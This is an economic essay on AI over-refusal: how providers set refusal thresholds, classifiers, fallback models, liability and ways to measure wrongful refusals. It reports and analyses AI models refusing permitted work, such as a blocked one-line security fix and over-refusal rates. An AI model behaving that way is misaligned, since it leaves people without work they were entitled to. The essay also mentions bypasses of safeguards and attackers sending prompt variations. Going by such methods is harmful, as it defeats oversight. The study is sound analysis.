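# The economics of over-refusal: how AI providers set refusal thresholds when the cost of wrongly refusing is hard to see

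## Refusals, wrongful refusals and who bears the cost of each error

Over-refusal happens when an AI system refuses harmless requests. Providers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train them to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also run separate filters over the traffic. No method separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so every provider refuses some people who meant no harm and answers some who did. How strict to be is partly an economic question, because these two errors cause different losses for different people, and the provider bears only part of the losses from either.

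./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards*, an angry blog post from November 2026, describes a typical case. A software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for easy ways to improve the security of his own product. It found an oversight with a one-line fix, but when he agreed to go ahead, Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers an exemption for legitimate security work, but he objected that it meant waiting several business days, providing an identity document and losing any exemption from data retention, with no certainty of approval. He turned instead to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including GLM 5.3. They confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the fix.

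The engineer lost time and the use of the tool he had chosen. His product's customers stayed exposed to the flaw a little longer, presumably without knowing that an AI filter had contributed. Anthropic lost a piece of work to a competing model and was the subject of a hostile blog post, which most refused users will not bother to write. Attackers also lose something when they have to use a weaker model, and Anthropic restricts its strongest models for that reason, so the engineer goes too far when he says that criminals lost nothing because they can use open models with the safeguards removed.

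The block was probably a mistake by Anthropic's own classification. In its description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic classifies fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign and calls any block on that work a likely false positive. The engineer does not say which Claude model he was using. He also complains that Claude will not help him test whether published attack code would work against his own services. That refusal is harder to classify because such testing comes close to exploit development, which Anthropic lists as high-risk dual use. Dual-use knowledge or work has both legitimate and harmful uses, and Anthropic deliberately blocks the high-risk kind until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

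For counting costs, a false positive is a harmless request treated as harmful, whatever the provider's rules say about the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the filter is triggered by content outside the area the company meant to block. Suppose a vaccine researcher is blocked after asking how to grow a virus. This is a false positive in the broader sense, but not in the narrower one if the company meant to block that subject. A provider could therefore have almost no false positives in the narrower sense and still refuse many harmless requests. A false negative is a harmful request that gets an answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused.

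### Where a refusal arises

A refusal is any outcome in which a request does not get the answer the model could give. Some refusals come from the model itself. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, generally favors cultivated judgment over fixed rules and says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. This kind of training sets no numerical threshold that an engineer could adjust, so the provider has to train again to change the refusals substantially. When OpenAI wanted a model that would refuse fewer high-risk dual-use security requests, it trained a separate one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

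A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. It runs alongside the main model, so a request that the model would have answered can still fail. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memory, so a request may fail because of something the user never typed. At OpenAI, some cybersecurity and biology requests are held for an additional automated check, after which the user sees either the answer or a notice that the content can't be shown. After a run of flagged requests, OpenAI may temporarily apply the check to everything the account sends to certain models, on any subject, so a false positive can also delay unrelated requests.

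The refusal threshold is the estimated probability of harm above which a system refuses a request. Google lets outside developers adjust the classifier's threshold. In Google's *Safety settings*, the option "block few" stops only content with a high probability of being unsafe, while "block most" also stops content with a low probability. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* adds a second scale for severity, and by default its filters consider both severity and probability.

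Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the "safety margin", and the company controls how wide it is. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, and the number of wrongful refusals accepted to avoid missing one harmful request should depend on what each error costs. A classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors.

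A provider can also set different thresholds for different people. Under verified access, it loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI gives vetted security defenders fewer classifier refusals, and the exemption that the engineer rejected is Anthropic's equivalent. Telling a model that one has permission doesn't substitute for verification. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which drew on 2,390 examples from a US collegiate cyber-defence competition, found that models refused more often when users explicitly said they were authorised to do the task.

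When a classifier flags a request, the provider can fall back to a less capable model instead of refusing. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) describe how this works in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, written for developers at that model's launch. If the classifier blocks a request, the system retries it on the older Claude Opus 4.8, provided the developer has asked for this in that call. Otherwise, the developer receives a refusal. OpenAI lets the user choose between retrying on a faster, weaker model and waiting.

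A fallback has no threshold of its own, so it makes each false positive less harmful without changing how many occur. The user gets a weaker model's answer, which may be just as good on an easy question but much worse on a hard one. The loss can also be hard to notice. Anthropic's own apps display a notice when the model changes, but developers who stream responses get no such notice if the block comes before the first word. The stream starts with the weaker model's answer, and the developer can learn of the switch from the model name and usage record in the response.

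### Four outcomes

A request is harmful or harmless, and the provider answers or refuses it. Each of the four possible outcomes has its own distribution of gains and losses.

| Request and decision | User | Provider | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | Gets the answer | Earns its fee | Lose nothing |
| Harmless, refused (false positive) | Loses the answer, or gets it late or from a weaker model | Loses some revenue and goodwill | Miss whatever the answer would have done for them |
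| Harmful, refused | Loses help, and may look elsewhere | Pays for the screening | Avoid the harm, unless the user finds help elsewhere |
| Harmful, answered (false negative) | Gets the help, and is sometimes the victim | Risks lawsuits, headlines and government orders | Suffer the harm |

The provider bears only part of the harm from either error. Refusing the engineer mostly hurts him and his customers. Helping an attacker mostly hurts the attacker's victims, and it hurts the provider only to the extent that courts, newspapers or governments hold it responsible. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that help which creates serious risks could damage Anthropic's reputation as well as its mission. A company that counted only its own losses could therefore err in either direction. It would refuse too much if harmful answers hurt it more reliably than losing users did, and too little if most of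 the harm fell on other people.

Who pays for a blocked request can change. Bricken and colleagues explained that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not bill for input that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output. On the later Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic does bill for these early blocks in some categories, including biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A biologist blocked by mistake can therefore be charged for the refused request. Anthropic chose the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, and it still does not bill for early cybersecurity blocks.

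### The same two errors in a card payment

A bank that approves or declines card payments faces a similar choice. When a customer pays, the details go through the merchant's bank and a card network such as Visa to the issuer, the bank that provided the card, which checks the account and looks for signs of fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) gives the example of a $100 sale on which the merchant pays $3 in fees and keeps $97. The largest part of the fee is interchange, which goes to the issuer and was roughly $1.50 to $2.40 on a $100 Visa credit card purchase at a large retailer in 2023. The network typically takes 10 to 20 cents. A false decline, a legitimate payment rejected on suspicion of fraud, can cost the merchant the sale, the issuer its interchange and the network its fee, while the cardholder has to find another way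 to pay. If the issuer approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder can dispute it and have it reversed. From this reversal, called a chargeback, the issuer learns afterward that the payment was probably fraud. On US debit cards from larger banks in 2023, merchants bore about half of fraud losses, issuers 28% and cardholders 22%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*.

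An AI provider is in a position like the issuer's, because it gains a little from each good approval and may lose a lot from a bad one. When a single person asks a chatbot a question, no one corresponds exactly to the merchant. The closest match is a company that has built its own product on the provider's model and loses business when the model refuses its customers.

### Two premises

Researchers began studying language models' wrongful refusals later than their unsafe answers. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called the false refusal of safe prompts an "understudied problem", since earlier safety tests had mostly looked for models that were not safe enough. They wrote 250 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, and added 200 unsafe prompts because a model that answered everything would otherwise have had a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system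 prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. It mistook a question about where to buy a can of coke for a request for illegal drugs. Meta withdrew that system prompt after this and other criticism.

A model from the French company Mistral came close to that extreme. It refused almost none of the harmless prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a protective instruction reduced the unsafe answers but caused false refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4 struck a better balance than either of the other models, so some of what looked like excessive caution in 2023 was a failure to tell harmless prompts from unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to models being oversensitive to particular words.

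The economic explanation of over-refusal rests on two premises. The first is that the losses from wrongful refusals are spread across many users and hard to see. Each refusal causes a small loss, few users report it, and the provider seldom learns that the request was harmless. The second is that the losses from harmful answers are concentrated and visible, because a single answer can bring a lawsuit, a headline or a government order against a named company. If both premises are true, a provider that sets its refusal threshold by the losses it can observe will refuse more than it would if it counted them all.

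Anthropic has written that it understood Fable 5's large safety margin would frustrate users, and accepted this so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available. A provider may know that wrongful refusals have a cost and consider it worth accepting, but it may still not know how large that cost is.

The second premise is weak because the visibility of an error doesn't always match the harm it does. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. But when Anthropic tested the reported technique, less capable models found the same software flaws. The suspension was very visible, yet by the company's account the answer that led to it gave an attacker nothing new. Serious harm can also go unnoticed, because someone who got real help with an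 attack has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never connect the damage with an AI model. If that is common, providers may be refusing too little.

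## The refusal threshold as a cost calculation

Suppose a provider estimates that a request has a probability p of being harmful. If the provider refuses and the request was harmless, people lose an amount B. If it answers and the request was harmful, people suffer harm H. Correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because the loss occurs only if the request was harmless, and answering has an expected cost of p × H. The provider should refuse when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

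p > B / (B + H)

The fraction on the right is the refusal threshold. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gave the general rule for yes-or-no decisions where one error is worse than the other, and pointed out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. It can also be rational to refuse a request to an AI model that is probably harmless. If the harm is nine times the loss, the threshold is 10%, so the provider should refuse a request that has an 89% chance of being harmless, because the remaining 11% is above the threshold.

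B and H both measure the difference between answering and refusing. H is small if the user could easily find the same help elsewhere, and B is small if another model would answer just as well. Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. A provider that counts its fee as a gain from answering and the lost fee as a cost of refusing counts that part of B twice.

The costs of wrongly refusing and wrongly answering also vary from case to case, so the threshold should vary too. In Elkan's card example, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2%. By the same reasoning,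 the threshold should be lower for a question about growing a virus than for one about picking a lock. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, says the company sets safeguards separately for each model and subject, according to what the model can do.

### The provider's own threshold

So far B and H have covered everyone's losses. A provider that looks only at its own position counts a share a of the loss from a wrongful refusal and a share b of the harm from a harmful answer. Its threshold is then:

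p > aB / (aB + bH)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that refusing a harmless request costs people $40 and answering a harmful one costs them $20,000.

| Whose losses count | Refusing a harmless request | Answering a harmful request | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $40 | $20,000 | 0.2% |
| The provider's, with a = 0.1 and b = 1 | $4 | $20,000 | 0.02% |
| The provider's, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 | $4 | $1,000 | 0.4% |

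If a request has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, answering it has an expected cost of $20 and refusing it costs almost $40, so it should be answered. A provider that bears all of the harm but only about $4 of the cost of refusing will refuse it. If the chance of harm is 0.3%, the expected cost of answering rises to $60, so the provider should refuse. But if the provider bears only a twentieth of the harm, it compares $3 with $4 and answers. Each decision is right for the provider but leaves everyone together about $20 worse off.

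Only the ratio of a to b matters. The provider refuses too much if a is smaller than b, and too little if a is larger. A provider that bore a tenth of both losses would choose the same threshold as one that bore all of them. Showing that providers refuse too much therefore requires showing that they bear a smaller share of the losses from wrongful refusals than of the harm from harmful answers, which may be true for some subjects and not others. A provider that also cares about other people's losses will act as if its shares were larger than its accounts suggest.

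### What a wrongful refusal costs the provider

The most direct loss from a wrong refusal is the fee. AI companies charge developers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request with 5,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output earned it $0.05 plus $0.10, or $0.15. The price didn't depend on how much the answer was worth to the user. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the same request now earns $0.12.

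If the refusal costs people $40, the provider's lost fee of $0.15 is less than 0.4% of that loss, and part of the fee would have gone on computing anyway. A provider that weighed only the fee against the full $20,000 of harm would refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 133,000 chance of being harmful. It would set the right threshold only if it expected to bear just $75 of the $20,000. Similarly, a card issuer would have earned only a small percentage of a sale it stops.

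Most of a therefore has to come from lost future business. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer spends $2,000 a year and that one wrongful refusal in 500 makes such a customer leave for a year. Each wrongful refusal then costs the provider $4 in expected revenue, which gives the a of 0.1 in the table. If the true rate is one in 5,000, a is about 0.01 and, from its own point of view, the provider should worry much less about refusing people. The difference between those two rates would be hard to see in a company's sales figures.

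The cost of a wrongful refusal also depends on the pricing plan. When a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, refusing a request loses no immediate revenue and may save the provider the cost of computing an answer. If computing capacity is short, the refusal also frees some of it for another customer. The provider loses revenue only if the subscriber later cancels or moves to a cheaper plan. Anthropic has used both flat fees and usage charges for Fable 5. At launch, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge for usage after that, until it had enough capacity to make the model a standard part of those plans again. The same wrongful refusal could therefore cost Anthropic different amounts depending on the date.

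Charging for refused requests, as Anthropic does for some that it blocks before any output, further reduces the provider's loss. The charge now applies to Fable 5 too, so a user pays 5 cents for a request with 5,000 input tokens if the biology classifier blocks it at that stage. The charge also covers requests that might help someone build a competing AI model and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. If a classifier in any category stops the answer halfway through, the user pays for the input and the output so far, 10 cents in this example, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer. If a weaker model takes over, the user also pays separately for its answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

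These sums are small compared with the possible loss of a customer, though a biologist who attaches 200,000 tokens of research papers could pay $2 for a blocked request. Anthropic limits the early charge to categories with few false positives, so the charge does least to reduce *a* where wrongful refusals are most common.

When the main model writes the refusal itself, the provider may bill it like any other answer. In *Issue*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 3 Pro had blocked unsafe prompts without charge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned about them and wrote a refusal, and Google charged for every token. If so, Google keeps most of its revenue on such a request when the model refuses, and the user pays without getting a useful answer.

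### What a harmful answer costs the provider

Lawsuits, lost reputation and government action all raise b. Although b is called a share, it can be greater than 1. For example, Fable 5's suspension probably harmed Anthropic more than the answer that led to it harmed anyone else. For requests that help a rival copy a model, much of the loss is the provider's own lost business, so b is probably high there too.

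Changes in the law could shift b substantially. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed protecting developers who join a private oversight scheme from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) when users misuse their models. Statutory duties, such as those under consumer protection law, would still apply. This protection would lower b, and the scheme's own standards would have to supply the caution that the threat of lawsuits now produces.

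Very large harms also lower b because a company can't pay out more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. A power company with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe.

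The provider's refusal threshold therefore stops falling once the harm exceeds what the firm could lose. A firm worth $5 billion that was liable for all the harm its model caused would choose the same threshold for requests that could lead to a $5 billion disaster as for requests that could lead to a $50 billion one, although the second threshold should be about ten times lower. If providers considered only liability, they would be most likely to under-refuse the most dangerous requests, which are also the ones they say they worry about most.

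The liability rule also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, and Shavell showed that a firm with few enough assets will take no care at all. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. This gives it a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard removes the liability completely, and some firms will do so even though they couldn't pay for the full harm. If courts treated a certain quality of safety classifier as proper care, a provider would have a strong reason to reach that standard and little legal reason to exceed it. It might also release more dangerous models than it should, since it would not pay for harm that its classifier missed despite meeting the standard.

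It is uncertain how close AI companies are to this limit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether they could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were each extremely likely to be able to pay. Many startups plausibly could not, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. Startups' finances change fast, so figures from 2025 are a poor guide to what they could pay now.

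Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, had expected this problem to be the main distortion in the industry but concluded that it wasn't. Shavell's model includes only a firm's current assets. It leaves out future profits, which may be worth far more for a fast-growing AI company, and what founders care about besides money. Trout doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That seems right for harms of that size. But even a firm that counts all its future profits has a limit to what it can lose, and some of the disasters that AI companies plan for would exceed it.

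Insurance could move the limit. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposed making developers strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful the customer is, and weakens the incentive to be careful when they can't. An AI company's insurer would need to know how often the classifiers miss harmful requests, but would have little reason of its own to ask how often they block harmless ones.

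### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its blocks are mistakes.

The filter can still be worth having. With the invented costs of $40 and $20,000, it prevents $1.9 million of harm and causes $400,000 of losses. But if only 10 requests in a million are harmful, it prevents $190,000 of harm and causes the same losses, so people would be better off without it. A provider that bears all the harm but only a tenth of the losses would compare $190,000 with $40,000 and keep the filter running.

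The result of the calculation depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, which outsiders rarely know. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) studied AI models that accept both text and images, and found that attaching a blank image to a harmless text request raised the refusal rate by 20 to 39 percentage points, depending on the image's size and color. It then calculated how many times worse a harmful answer would have to be than a false refusal to justify this extra caution. That ratio varied by a factor of 2.4 across the three models and by a factor of 100 across assumptions about how common harmful requests are. The calculation left out how severe the harm was and whether users could get the same answer elsewhere, which would also change the result.

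Ling and Sheng (2008) explained in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the proportion of harmful cases has the same effect on the cost calculation as doubling the cost of missing one. A provider that overestimates the number of attackers tenfold will therefore be as overcautious as one that overestimates the damage tenfold.

The rarity of harmful requests also affects how to read a classifier's score. Suppose a provider trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a request a 99% probability of being harmful. That figure is right only if half of all traffic is harmful. Elkan gave a formula for correcting it to a different proportion. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the corrected probability is about 1%. This is still above the example's 0.2% threshold, so the provider should refuse, even though the user is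 almost certainly innocent. When the probabilities are unreliable, Ling and Sheng suggested testing different cutoffs on labelled examples to choose one. This requires only that the classifier rank requests in roughly the right order of risk, but the examples must still reflect how common harmful requests are in real traffic.

### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

The provider can reduce the 10,000 wrongful blocks in two ways. Suppose it raises the threshold until the filter blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests, which also lowers the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 70%. Users gain $360,000 from the 9,000 harmless requests that now go through, but the 25 additional harmful answers cause $500,000 of harm. If the provider instead builds a classifier that blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests and still catches 95% of harmful ones, users gain the same $360,000 with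 no additional harm, and the only added cost is building and running the classifier.

A better classifier doesn't change the right threshold, because B and H stay the same. It gives a larger share of harmless requests a probability well below the threshold and a larger share of harmful ones a probability well above it, so fewer requests fall near the threshold.

In experiments at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues held the level of protection fixed and found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. Their system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from a much harder one written for experts. Because larger classifiers did better, the researchers concluded that the problem was mainly the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. When a weak classifier blocks an expert's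 harmless question, the refusal therefore reflects the technology's limits as well as the provider's caution.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) held the refusal rate fixed by setting an older system and a newer one to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. They then paid people to look for ways around both. The newer system judged each answer together with its question, while the older one judged questions and answers separately. People found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt in the newer system, though the exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on 13 weaknesses in one system and 2 in the other. The newer system also cost about 50% more to run.

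Anthropic's final version was cheaper and more accurate. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Sharma and colleagues described. It also held up better against attackers over more than 1,700 hours of testing, whereas raising the threshold alone should have weakened its protection.

Part of the improvement came from checking in two stages. A first classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate one, which decides. In one version, the first stage flagged about 10% of traffic. Refusing all of that traffic would have been intolerable, but a false alarm at this stage uses only a little extra compute, so by the same formula the first threshold can be very low. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar method used by researchers at Google. A detector that uses little compute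 sends only the cases close to its threshold to a model that uses more, since a second opinion is most likely to change the decision there. The combination balanced compute and accuracy better than either part alone, although sending too many cases to the second model made the results worse.

A system can also have more than one threshold. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model respond first and then checks whether the response suits the request. If the model has answered a request whose risk score is above an upper threshold, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. If it has refused a request that scores below a lower threshold, the system has it try again. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the first response stands. This avoids forcing a decision on weak evidence, but someone still has to choose both thresholds, and the costs of wrongly answering and wrongly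 refusing matter to each choice.

### When a weaker model answers instead

A fallback reduces B because a harmless user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. Suppose that difference is a tenth of the original loss, or $4, and that the weaker model is useless to an attacker. The threshold based on everyone's losses then falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, which was ten times too strict when a blocked user got no answer. A provider with a fallback could block ten times as many harmless requests and cause the same total loss. If only one of two systems has a fallback, their over-refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to which causes its users greater losses.

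The weaker model may also help attackers, in which case blocking prevents less harm. If f is the share of B that the harmless user still loses and g is the share of H that the fallback prevents, the threshold becomes:

p > fB / (fB + gH)

When f and g are equal, the fallback doesn't change the threshold. Blocking more is justified only if the weaker model serves harmless users nearly as well while being much less useful to attackers. This may be true of routine security questions, where an older model knows the answer but can't carry out a complicated attack. It is less likely in cutting-edge research, where the ability that makes the stronger model dangerous is often the one the researcher wants.

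Anthropic relied on this argument when it launched Fable 5. It called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to that model. For a student with a textbook question, f was probably close to zero. It was much higher for working biologists. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still advised against using either model for professional biology research or drug development.

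Some of the loss also continues after the blocked question. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. For developers who use automatic fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour, which avoids paying for another attempt that the classifier would probably block. A false positive can therefore weaken many later answers, and a provider that counts it as a single weaker answer will set f too low and block too much.

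## What a provider can and cannot learn from a refused request

To check its refusal threshold, a provider needs to know how often it refuses, how many of those refusals were wrong, and how much each wrong one hurt the user. Refusals are easy to count. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported from early data that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Its systems could produce that figure without anyone judging whether the users meant harm, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were mistakes.

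An average refusal rate also doesn't show how refusals are spread across users. A rate of 5% could mean that every user loses the stronger model in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 loses it in every session. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a working biologist's rate was probably far above 5%. Refusals written by the main model are harder to count than classifier blocks, because a person or another model has to recognize the text as a refusal.

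### Learning only from answered requests

To know whether a refusal was wrong, a provider would ideally know what the user would have done with the answer. A decision-maker has one-sided feedback when it learns the outcomes only of the cases it lets through. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) illustrates this with a taster who picks up one apple at a time and either bites it or throws it away. Biting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the taster never finds out which of the discarded apples were good.

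In a fuller version published in 2000, the same three researchers worked out how much this ignorance costs. Suppose a learner that always hears the right answer afterward would, over T decisions, bite at most A rotten apples and discard at most R good ones. They showed how to turn it into a learner that hears only about the apples it bites and makes, on average, no more than this many mistakes:

A + 2√(T × R)

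Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) restate this result in *Apple Tasting*. With a million decisions and A and R both equal to 10, the guaranteed maximum rises from 20 mistakes to about 6,300. The extra mistakes come from experimenting. If the learner bites a random fraction q of the apples it would otherwise discard, it may bite up to q × T rotten ones. It also wrongly discards about 1/q good apples, on average, before it discovers each of its R errors. The total is smallest when q is √(R/T), or about 0.3% in this example, which gives about 3,160 mistakes of each kind.

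Helmbold, Littlestone and Long also proved that, for some problems, no method can avoid a cost of this kind. Raman and colleagues analyze two cases that help to explain why. If exactly one variety of apple is rotten, the taster can bite everything, have one bad mouthful and avoid that variety afterwards. If exactly one variety is good, a taster who discards everything learns nothing, and the expected number of mistakes keeps growing with the square root of the number of apples. A provider that begins by blocking nearly a whole subject is closer to the second case. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a widely applicable method that doesn't need randomness, but with any method the taster has to bite some apples that they expect to be rotten.

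An AI provider usually can't find out whether a request was harmful, even by answering it. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment can expect a chargeback within weeks or months, but a provider whose model helps someone plan an attack may never hear of it.

One-sided feedback also distorts the records that a decision-maker uses to test a new system. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge released them. The released defendants aren't a random sample, and the judge may have noticed things that aren't in the file. An algorithm's success on released defendants therefore doesn't show how well it would do on jailed ones.

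Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of a similar 100. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and selects the 20 it ranks as riskiest to jail. The court knows what happened to the remaining 70, so researchers can compare their outcomes with those of the 70 the strict judge released. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

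Contraction can evaluate a policy that is stricter than the most lenient decision-maker, but not one that is more lenient, which makes it much less useful for studying over-refusal. If the same classifier blocks every request above a certain score, no decision-maker has answered any of them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) considers cases on which human experts consistently agree. If there is reason to think they agree because they know the subject, it proposes adding those cases to the data with the experts' verdict as the outcome. A provider could treat unanimous reviewers the same way, but it would also copy any mistake they all make.

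Statisticians are still working on better methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer ones that Ben-Michael and co-authors demonstrated in a criminal justice setting. The underlying difficulty is that the data come from the same decisions the researchers hope to improve.

### Releasing a random sample

The standard remedy is to answer a few flagged requests at random. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 requests and the provider answers 100 of them this way. If 97 prove harmless, each stands for 100 flagged requests, so about 9,700 of the 10,000 were harmless.

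The estimate of harmless requests is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9,150 to 9,940. The estimate of harmful requests is much less precise. The sample suggests 300, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 850. The number of harmful requests matters more for setting the threshold. At the invented costs used earlier, $40 for a wrongful refusal and $20,000 for a harmful answer, blocking all 10,000 requests is worthwhile if more than about 20 are harmful. If exactly 20 were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about four times out of five. The provider would have to release several thousand requests to tell whether blocking them all was worthwhile.

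Card companies can run such experiments more easily. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat explained why a company needs them. He described a fraud model that looked much worse when the company retrained it a year later on the same amount of data. This happened mainly because the first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the second had few examples of that blocked fraud to learn from.

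Manapat's solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked, and to give each a weight of 20. In his made-up example, the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. Stripe releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. After weighting, these represent about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 legitimate payments, so one block in five would have been a mistake. Another 10,000 frauds had scores too low to block, so the model would catch 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Stripe could use the same weighted data to train a new model or test other thresholds.

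Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraud. Manapat recommended releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He suggested setting a budget for the losses, such as $10,000 a month of fraud let through on purpose, and said the company should spend it where it is least certain. Each released payment is weighted by one divided by its chance of release. The drawback is that a payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe first tracked its results over a rolling 90 days, the estimates jumped whenever a payment like that entered or left the period.

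The calculation also assumes that the released cases are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking a whole payment session together. This matters even more for AI. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If a provider released 1% of blocked requests at random, someone who sent 300 variations would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The provider would have to randomize by account or conversation rather than by request, and keep attackers from opening new accounts to get another chance.

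Random release is unacceptable where one error could be catastrophic. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for blocking so much biology at Fable 5's launch. Suppose one flagged request in a million would lead to $10 billion of harm if the model answered it. Each random release then has an expected harm of $10,000, and a sample of 100 has an expected harm of $1 million. The provider would also learn almost nothing about the danger, because the sample would almost certainly contain no harmful request. Random release suits subjects where the worst answer does limited damage, such as insults or lock picking.

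### Reading a request instead of answering it

A bank can't tell whether a payment is fraudulent just by looking at it more closely, because a $600 television costs the same whether the cardholder or a thief buys it. An AI provider has the user's own words, and often the conversation around them. It can pick 100 flagged requests at random and have reviewers read them without answering any. Reviewers can usually see that a request is harmless if it asks what a blood test result means or how to fix a known bug.

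The provider can also run its classifier on questions it already knows are harmless. Sharma and colleagues did this with questions from chemistry exams. This test puts no one at risk, and the provider can repeat it whenever it changes the classifier. But the result depends on which questions it uses, and exam questions aren't a sample of what users ask.

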